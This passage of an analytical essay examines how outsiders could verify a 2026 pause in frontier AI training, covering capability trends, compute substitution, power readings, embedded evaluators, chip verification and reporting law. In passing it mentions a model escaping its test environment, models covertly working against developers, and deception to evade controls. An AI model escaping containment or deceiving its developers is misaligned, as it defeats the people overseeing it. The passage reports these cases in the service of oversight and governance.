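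Comparing several models with a trend is more reliable than looking at one horizon, because some errors affect every model alike and cancel out. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although a systematic error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

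Even a 10 percent error in the doubling time could hide the effect of a short pause. Over six months, that error would put the expected horizon anywhere from 10 percent below the central forecast to 14 percent above it. The effect of a complete two-week stop would fall within that range.

Testing more models makes a drop below the trend easier to detect, but each extra model helps only a little. If models typically land about 30 percent above or below the trend (a guess), detecting the drop from a two-week stop with reasonable confidence would require testing about 35 models released after it. A 39-day stop would require about five, and a three-month stop might be detectable from one. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test each model, publishes results only for public models and skips some releases, so the first useful result could come long after the pause.

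Other tests give different time horizons and growth rates from METR's. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's estimate. It estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8. At that rate, a complete two-week stop would leave the horizon only 6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

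Difficulty also rises unevenly along METR's time scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A baseline fitted to models that were improving within the 2-to-30-minute range would be too steep, and the ordinary slowdown afterwards could be mistaken for the effect of a pause.

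Real work inside the companies shows yet another trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with the lengths of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time in actual use. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This shortfall doesn't show that OpenAI's two pauses, both of which fell within those months, slowed development, because a forecast that was already far too high would produce the same result.

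### Scores and releases seen from inside

A company can measure a slowdown better than outside testers can because it can score models before release. Composite scores can also reveal smaller changes than time horizons can, but a two-week pause would still be hard to detect. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's composite scores, in which the recent trend rises 29 points a year. At that rate, a two-week pause would leave scores 1.1 points lower than they would otherwise have been. That is less than the 1.6 to 1.7 points between the models in two pairs, each of which dprkay took to be two versions of the same underlying model.

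The redrawn graphs also show that whether progress counts as a slowdown depends on the trend line. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old pace, according to Mowshowitz. One of dprkay's versions has a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. If Anthropic now progressed at 1.75 times the old pace, it would be slowing down relative to the 1.9 baseline but speeding up relative to the 1.63 baseline.

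Another of Chan and colleagues' metrics, the compute needed to reach a fixed score, has similar limits. They propose comparing it from year to year, and a precise estimate may require training extra models. A company that trained them during a pause would increase its research compute while checking whether that compute had fallen.

Release dates are public and easy to check, but a slowdown takes time to affect them, and a company can give a small update a new version number. Anyone comparing the dates with the original schedule also needs to know what score the company expected from each model. If a model came out on time but scored only what the company had expected from its predecessor, the pause may have set development back a full generation without delaying the release.

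### The pauses of 2026 by these measures

In this table, "unpublished" means the company almost certainly has the figure, and "unknown" means even the company may not be able to work it out.

| Measure | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and end condition | Known: OpenAI disclosed the RL pause after it ended, and announced the Astra restriction as it began, with no end date | Known: disclosed after most work had resumed | Known: disclosed during the pause, with only a general end condition |
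| Research compute against a baseline | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Substitution ratio | Known for one week of RL, about 0.85; otherwise unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Largest run | Partly known: on hold until August 28; size and planned progress unpublished | Unpublished | Partly known: OpenAI abandoned one run; its size and rank unpublished |
| Experiments | Partly known: a record number per active experimenter; total and sizes unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
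| Research use of the strongest model | Partly known: total agent use was high; Astra's part unpublished | Partly known: internal use continued; amount unpublished | Partly known: use with tools stopped; use of other models unpublished |
| Capability trend | Effect unknown | Effect unknown | Effect unknown |
| Later releases | Partly known: Astra came out several weeks late; original schedule unpublished | Unpublished whether any release moved | Partly known: GPT-6.2 followed in November; effect of the pause unknown |

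The companies could fill most of the gaps from existing records, except in the capability row, because no available test is precise enough to detect pauses this short. Compute figures are therefore better evidence about a pause of a few weeks, and capability scores are useful only for pauses that last months.

A future case would need only four sets of figures to show whether research compute fell, moved or came back later:

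1. The workloads that the pause covers, its start date and its end condition, published on the day it begins.
2. Weekly chip-hours for the paused work and for all other research, from eight weeks before the pause to twelve weeks after it.
3. The planned values of those chip-hours, from before the company considered a pause, and the usual error of such plans.
4. The planned and completed training of the largest run.

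Companies treat compute figures as highly sensitive because they reveal resources to competitors. A company could hide the size of its fleet by setting planned research compute at 100 and reporting everything else relative to it. Suppose it planned to use 20 for the paused work and 80 for other research during the weeks of a pause, and actually used 4 and 86. The paused work fell by 16 and other research rose by 6, so the substitution ratio was 6/16, or 0.375, and total research compute was 10 percent below plan. If plans usually miss by 3 percent, the 10 percent shortfall is a real reduction. If the company then used 10 percent more research compute than planned for the same number of weeks, it made up the lost compute, and the fourth set of figures would show whether its largest run had caught up too.

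## How outsiders could check that a pause is real

Even if a company published those four sets of figures, outsiders could check them only as far as their access allowed. Anyone can look up a release date, and a power company can read a meter, but usually only someone inside the company can see which jobs ran on which chips. The signs that are easiest to see are also the least informative about a pause of a few weeks.

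### What is visible from outside

Power use is the most direct outside sign of what a data centre is doing. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, 100,000 Blackwell chips draw about 200 megawatts, and the utility that supplies the site can see when demand falls. Suppose all of these chips are doing research, a pause stops a run on 40,000 of them, and an idle chip still draws half a kilowatt (a rough guess):

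| What happens to the freed chips | Power use | Research compute |
|---|---|---|
| All move to other research | 200 megawatts | Unchanged |
| All serve customers | 200 megawatts | 40 percent lower |
| 85 percent move to other research, the rest sit idle | 191 megawatts | 6 percent lower |
| All sit idle | 140 megawatts | 40 percent lower |

The first two rows have the same power use, although research is unchanged in one and has fallen by 40 percent in the other. A busy data centre is therefore very weak evidence for or against a pause. A fall of 60 megawatts would be good evidence that chips had stopped, but a fall of 9 megawatts could come from cooler weather or a repair. Chips also tend to draw less power when they generate text than in pretraining, so power use could fall even if every chip were still used for research. Cloud companies rent space in the same buildings to several customers,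 so a reading for a whole site may not show what any one of them is doing.

Construction and cloud contracts change too slowly to show a short pause. A data centre takes many months to build, and its tenant pays the same rent whether or not the chips are training a model. These signs would be more useful for a pause of a year or more, because a company that expected to train much less for two years would probably cancel orders or sublet buildings, and its suppliers and investors would notice.

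Companies can also publish figures that outsiders could not collect themselves. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that OpenAI recently released its models' perplexity scores over time to help establish a common measure of progress. A flat stretch in those scores might eventually reveal a long pause in pretraining, but it would reveal much less about RL, which most of the 2026 pauses restricted.

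### Evaluators with employee-like access

Amodei proposed in September that frontier companies give outside evaluators "employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. An evaluator with that access could, in principle, look up where the chips went.

Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-level access in October. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes a group of six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It compared the researchers to the resident examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful but generous, because Anthropic,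 unlike a bank, can end its examiners' access.

The company gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can still require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are clearly better than those of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published in November, under which the company could redact any non-public information.

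The new terms are less clear about compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead. METR might therefore be able to see the chip figures for a pause but publish only its conclusion. A conclusion such as "Research compute was about a tenth lower than planned" would still be valuable, because it would reveal little to a competitor and readers could give it some weight if METR had checked the underlying records.

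METR may already have seen some of the evidence it would need to check the pause, because its November assessment used internal figures for training compute and began while some of Anthropic's RL environments were still paused. But METR has not published a finding on whether the pause reduced development.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, whose staff would work partly inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for on-site work, conversations with employees, disputes and publication.

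| Assessor | What it will study | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and records |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, and later the monitoring systems | One run in the first phase |
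| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models |

OpenAI chose this focus on alignment because it wanted to know whether its models are safe. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why finding this out requires people inside the company. The Hugging Face incident arose long before any model was ready for release, so testing a finished model could not have caught it. Nor could such testing confirm a pause, because a pause affects work that may never appear in a product.

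Critics think the assessors' access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to talk to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

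Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes the same about the programme as a whole, although he welcomes it and considers the partners credible. That seems fair, because OpenAI started the pilot voluntarily but it offers less than Altman promised in September.

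Several of the publication rules would affect a report on a pause:

- Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.
- OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
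- Transluce sends its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

If an engineer told Apollo that the chips from a paused run had gone to another model, Apollo would need records, or a statement from OpenAI, to confirm it. If Transluce learned the same thing and the other model was internal, it might be unable to publish the result, but the committee would receive it. These rules make a confidential check by the board more realistic than a public one.

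In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a security flaw, which an attacker could exploit, but it means a public report on an eleven-day pause would almost certainly come after the pause had ended.

### Whether any assessor can see the chip figures

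Checking for substitution requires knowing how many chips are assigned to each project each week. Nothing public confirms that any of OpenAI's four assessors may see these numbers. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI mentions model checkpoints (saved copies of a model), source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff. These examples don't include chip allocation across projects, and none of the four stated purposes requires it.

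METR could probably help verify the fourth set of figures, the planned and completed training of the largest run. It will have access to checkpoints and training records from OpenAI's largest RL run, which should show when the run stopped, when it restarted and how far it had got. They would not show what the same chips were used for in between.

Transluce can request additional access during its six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. But Transluce would have little reason to request chip figures while studying alignment tests.

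Extending these agreements to cover a pause would take little extra work. One assessor would need permission to read the company's compute plan, its cloud bills, and the records of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. The bills matter because someone outside the research teams produces them. If a company rents 100,000 chips for two weeks, it pays for 33.6 million chip-hours, and the jobs in the scheduler plus the recorded idle time should add up to about that number. If they add up to only 28 million, a sixth of the compute is unaccounted for.

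### What a safety case for a training run would show

The safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September could make the end of a pause easier to check. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the term to deploying a system in a given context, but OpenAI wants to use safety cases earlier, during training.

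OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. If a model had escaped its test environment during a run, the safety case for that run would presumably explain how engineers had closed the gap, who could stop the run, and what the investigation had found. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

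A safety case doesn't have to show where the chips went while the run was stopped. It supports the claim that one run may continue, so it could be complete and accurate even if every freed chip had moved to another model.

Safety cases could still reveal some substitution indirectly. If every frontier RL run needed one, an assessor who saw a safety case for a different frontier model dated during a pause would know that RL had probably moved to that model. Safety cases would miss smaller experiments, data generation and probably RL on older models, which is where most of the chips taken from Astra in August seem to have gone. Transluce will have access to OpenAI's safety case documentation, but it is unclear how many runs it covers.

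The main benefit of safety cases for a pause would be a clear end condition. The forum post *openai has already ended an internal pause* criticises OpenAI for promising to hold work until its safeguards met a "Critical standard" that it had never published. According to the post, outsiders would learn nothing even if the company's safety committee followed the process perfectly. This is a strong objection, and a safety case would answer it only if the company published the tests and passing scores in advance.

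### Checking the chips themselves

Technical verification aims to reduce how much anyone has to trust the company's own records. Much of the current work builds on a proposal by Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, for enforcing limits on large training runs. It has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the model's weights, or parameters, in its memory.
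2. The developer keeps a record of each training run that is detailed enough for an inspector to repeat parts of it.
3. Governments or inspectors track who owns the chips, so that they know how many there are to inspect.

An inspector then takes a random sample of chips and checks whether the logged fingerprints match a declared run. If a run uses a share *p* of all the chips, the chance that a sample of *k* chips includes at least one of them is:

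chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Share of chips in the run | Chips to inspect for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 40 percent | 6 |
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

Very large training runs are easy to find. If a company said it had stopped a run on 40 percent of its chips, an inspector could check the claim with a few logs. Small experiments are much harder to track one by one, and many of the freed chips are likely to go to them.

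The inspector can also repeat some of the declared work. For a training run, the inspector loads a saved version of the model, runs the next few steps on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved version. Repeating 1 percent of the steps takes about 1 percent of the run's compute. The two results will differ slightly because chips round numbers in different ways, so the inspector has to allow a small margin.

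Text generated by a model can be checked in a similar way. A model picks each token partly at random, but a checker who knows the random seed can run the same prompt again and should get almost the same tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) introduces a test of this kind that can detect when a provider has used an altered version of the promised model. However, the test only confirms which model produced the text, not whether the text was for a customer, an evaluation or the next training run.

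### Why inference jobs look alike

Power use and network traffic can help show what kind of work a data centre is doing without anyone reading the data. The chips in a pretraining run exchange results at every step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) describes swings large enough to cause problems for the electricity grid. Someone with detailed readings from inside a data centre could probably recognise a large pretraining run from this pattern.

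It is much harder to tell RL, data generation and customer service apart, because all three rely on inference. Other signs can separate some of them:

| Work | Thousands of chips work in step | Chips receive new weights | Requests come from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | No, the chips update their own | No |
| RL | Only while adjusting the model | Often, sometimes after every step | No |
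| Data generation | No | Rarely | No |
| Evaluation | No | With each new version tested | No |
| Researchers' agents | No | Rarely | No |
| Customer service | No | Rarely | Yes |

Reinforcement learning (RL) produces data transfers that outsiders could look for, because the chips that generate a model's attempts need the new version after each update. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, each update sends about 1,000 gigabytes to each copy. Regular transfers of this size are a good sign that a model is learning from its attempts, even if the company describes the job as something else.

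Data generation, evaluation and researchers' agents remain difficult to tell apart. This may matter less for judging a pause, because all three count towards total research compute. An inspector who needs only that total has to separate compute used to serve customers from all other compute, and records of customer use can help with this.

Suppose a company reports that 40,000 chips served customers for a week. If each chip generates 500 tokens a second, they could have produced about 12 trillion tokens. If the company's records show that customers received 6 trillion, half of the capacity is unaccounted for. Some of that gap will have ordinary causes, since companies keep spare chips for busy hours and use compute to process what customers send. The best comparison is therefore with the share of possible output that the same company's customers received before the pause. If that share is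 normally 60 percent and drops to 50 percent, an assessor should ask why.

Most of these methods are not ready for routine use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that together these could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI work, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. For a voluntary pause in the next year or two, giving a trusted person access to the scheduler and the bills is more realistic than relying on new hardware.

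### What the law requires companies to report

Current laws on frontier AI mostly concern dangerous incidents and companies' plans for preventing them. They do not appear to require companies to report a pause or a shift of compute.

| Law | Relevant duties | Duty to report a pause or a shift of chips |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | None |
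| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None apparent |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to the other states, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | None apparent |
| EU AI Act | Document each model, including its training compute; report serious incidents | None, but the European Commission can ask for information |

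California's law defines a critical safety incident by what a model does or the harm that results. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An escape like the one that led to OpenAI's September pause might qualify. If so, the company would have to report the escape to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it wouldn't have to say which training runs it stopped afterwards. The law also exempts these reports from public records requests.

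Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, staff likewise investigate an incident, decide whether the law requires a report, and send one if it does. The framework concerns risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, and moving chips from one model to another would not normally cause harm anywhere near that scale.

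A company could, however, use its framework to make a pause legally meaningful. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish and, within 30 days of a material change, to publish the new version with their reasons. If a company's framework said it would stop certain RL runs after a containment failure and report the chip-hours involved, the company could still drop that promise, but it would have to do so openly. Anthropic's withdrawal of its earlier commitment to pause shows why this would be useful.

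The Illinois audits may eventually help too. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes them as the first annual independent audits that any state requires of large frontier developers. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework would presumably also check any pause rule in that framework. But the audits do not begin until 2028, and an annual audit is better suited to reviewing records than to checking a pause in progress.

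The EU comes closest to having the power to demand figures on how a company divides its chips among its projects. Its documentation rules would not reveal this, because they cover the compute used to train a particular model. But the Commission can request further information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying with the law. It could probably ask about a pause if the company relied on the pause to show that it was controlling a serious risk. It would have a weaker case for demanding chip figures just to find out whether AI development had slowed.

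### False statements about a pause

A company that lied about a pause could face legal consequences even if it had no duty to announce one. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The prohibition would very likely apply to a company that announced it had stopped a dangerous training run and secretly continued it.

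The EU can fine a company for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. This would not cover statements in an ordinary blog post.

Securities law may be a stronger deterrent for companies that are preparing to sell shares. US rules prohibit false statements that would matter to investors, and a pause can matter to them because it may delay products and revenue. The damages could be far larger than $1 million.

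Substitution is a harder case because the company may never say anything false. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main antifraud rule over half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out, but not over pure silence. A company that truthfully said only "we paused RL on this model" would probably be safe, even if it moved the chips to other models. It would take a greater risk by saying "we slowed our AI research" while moving 85 percent of the chips to other models, though investors would still have to show that the omission mattered to them and that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.
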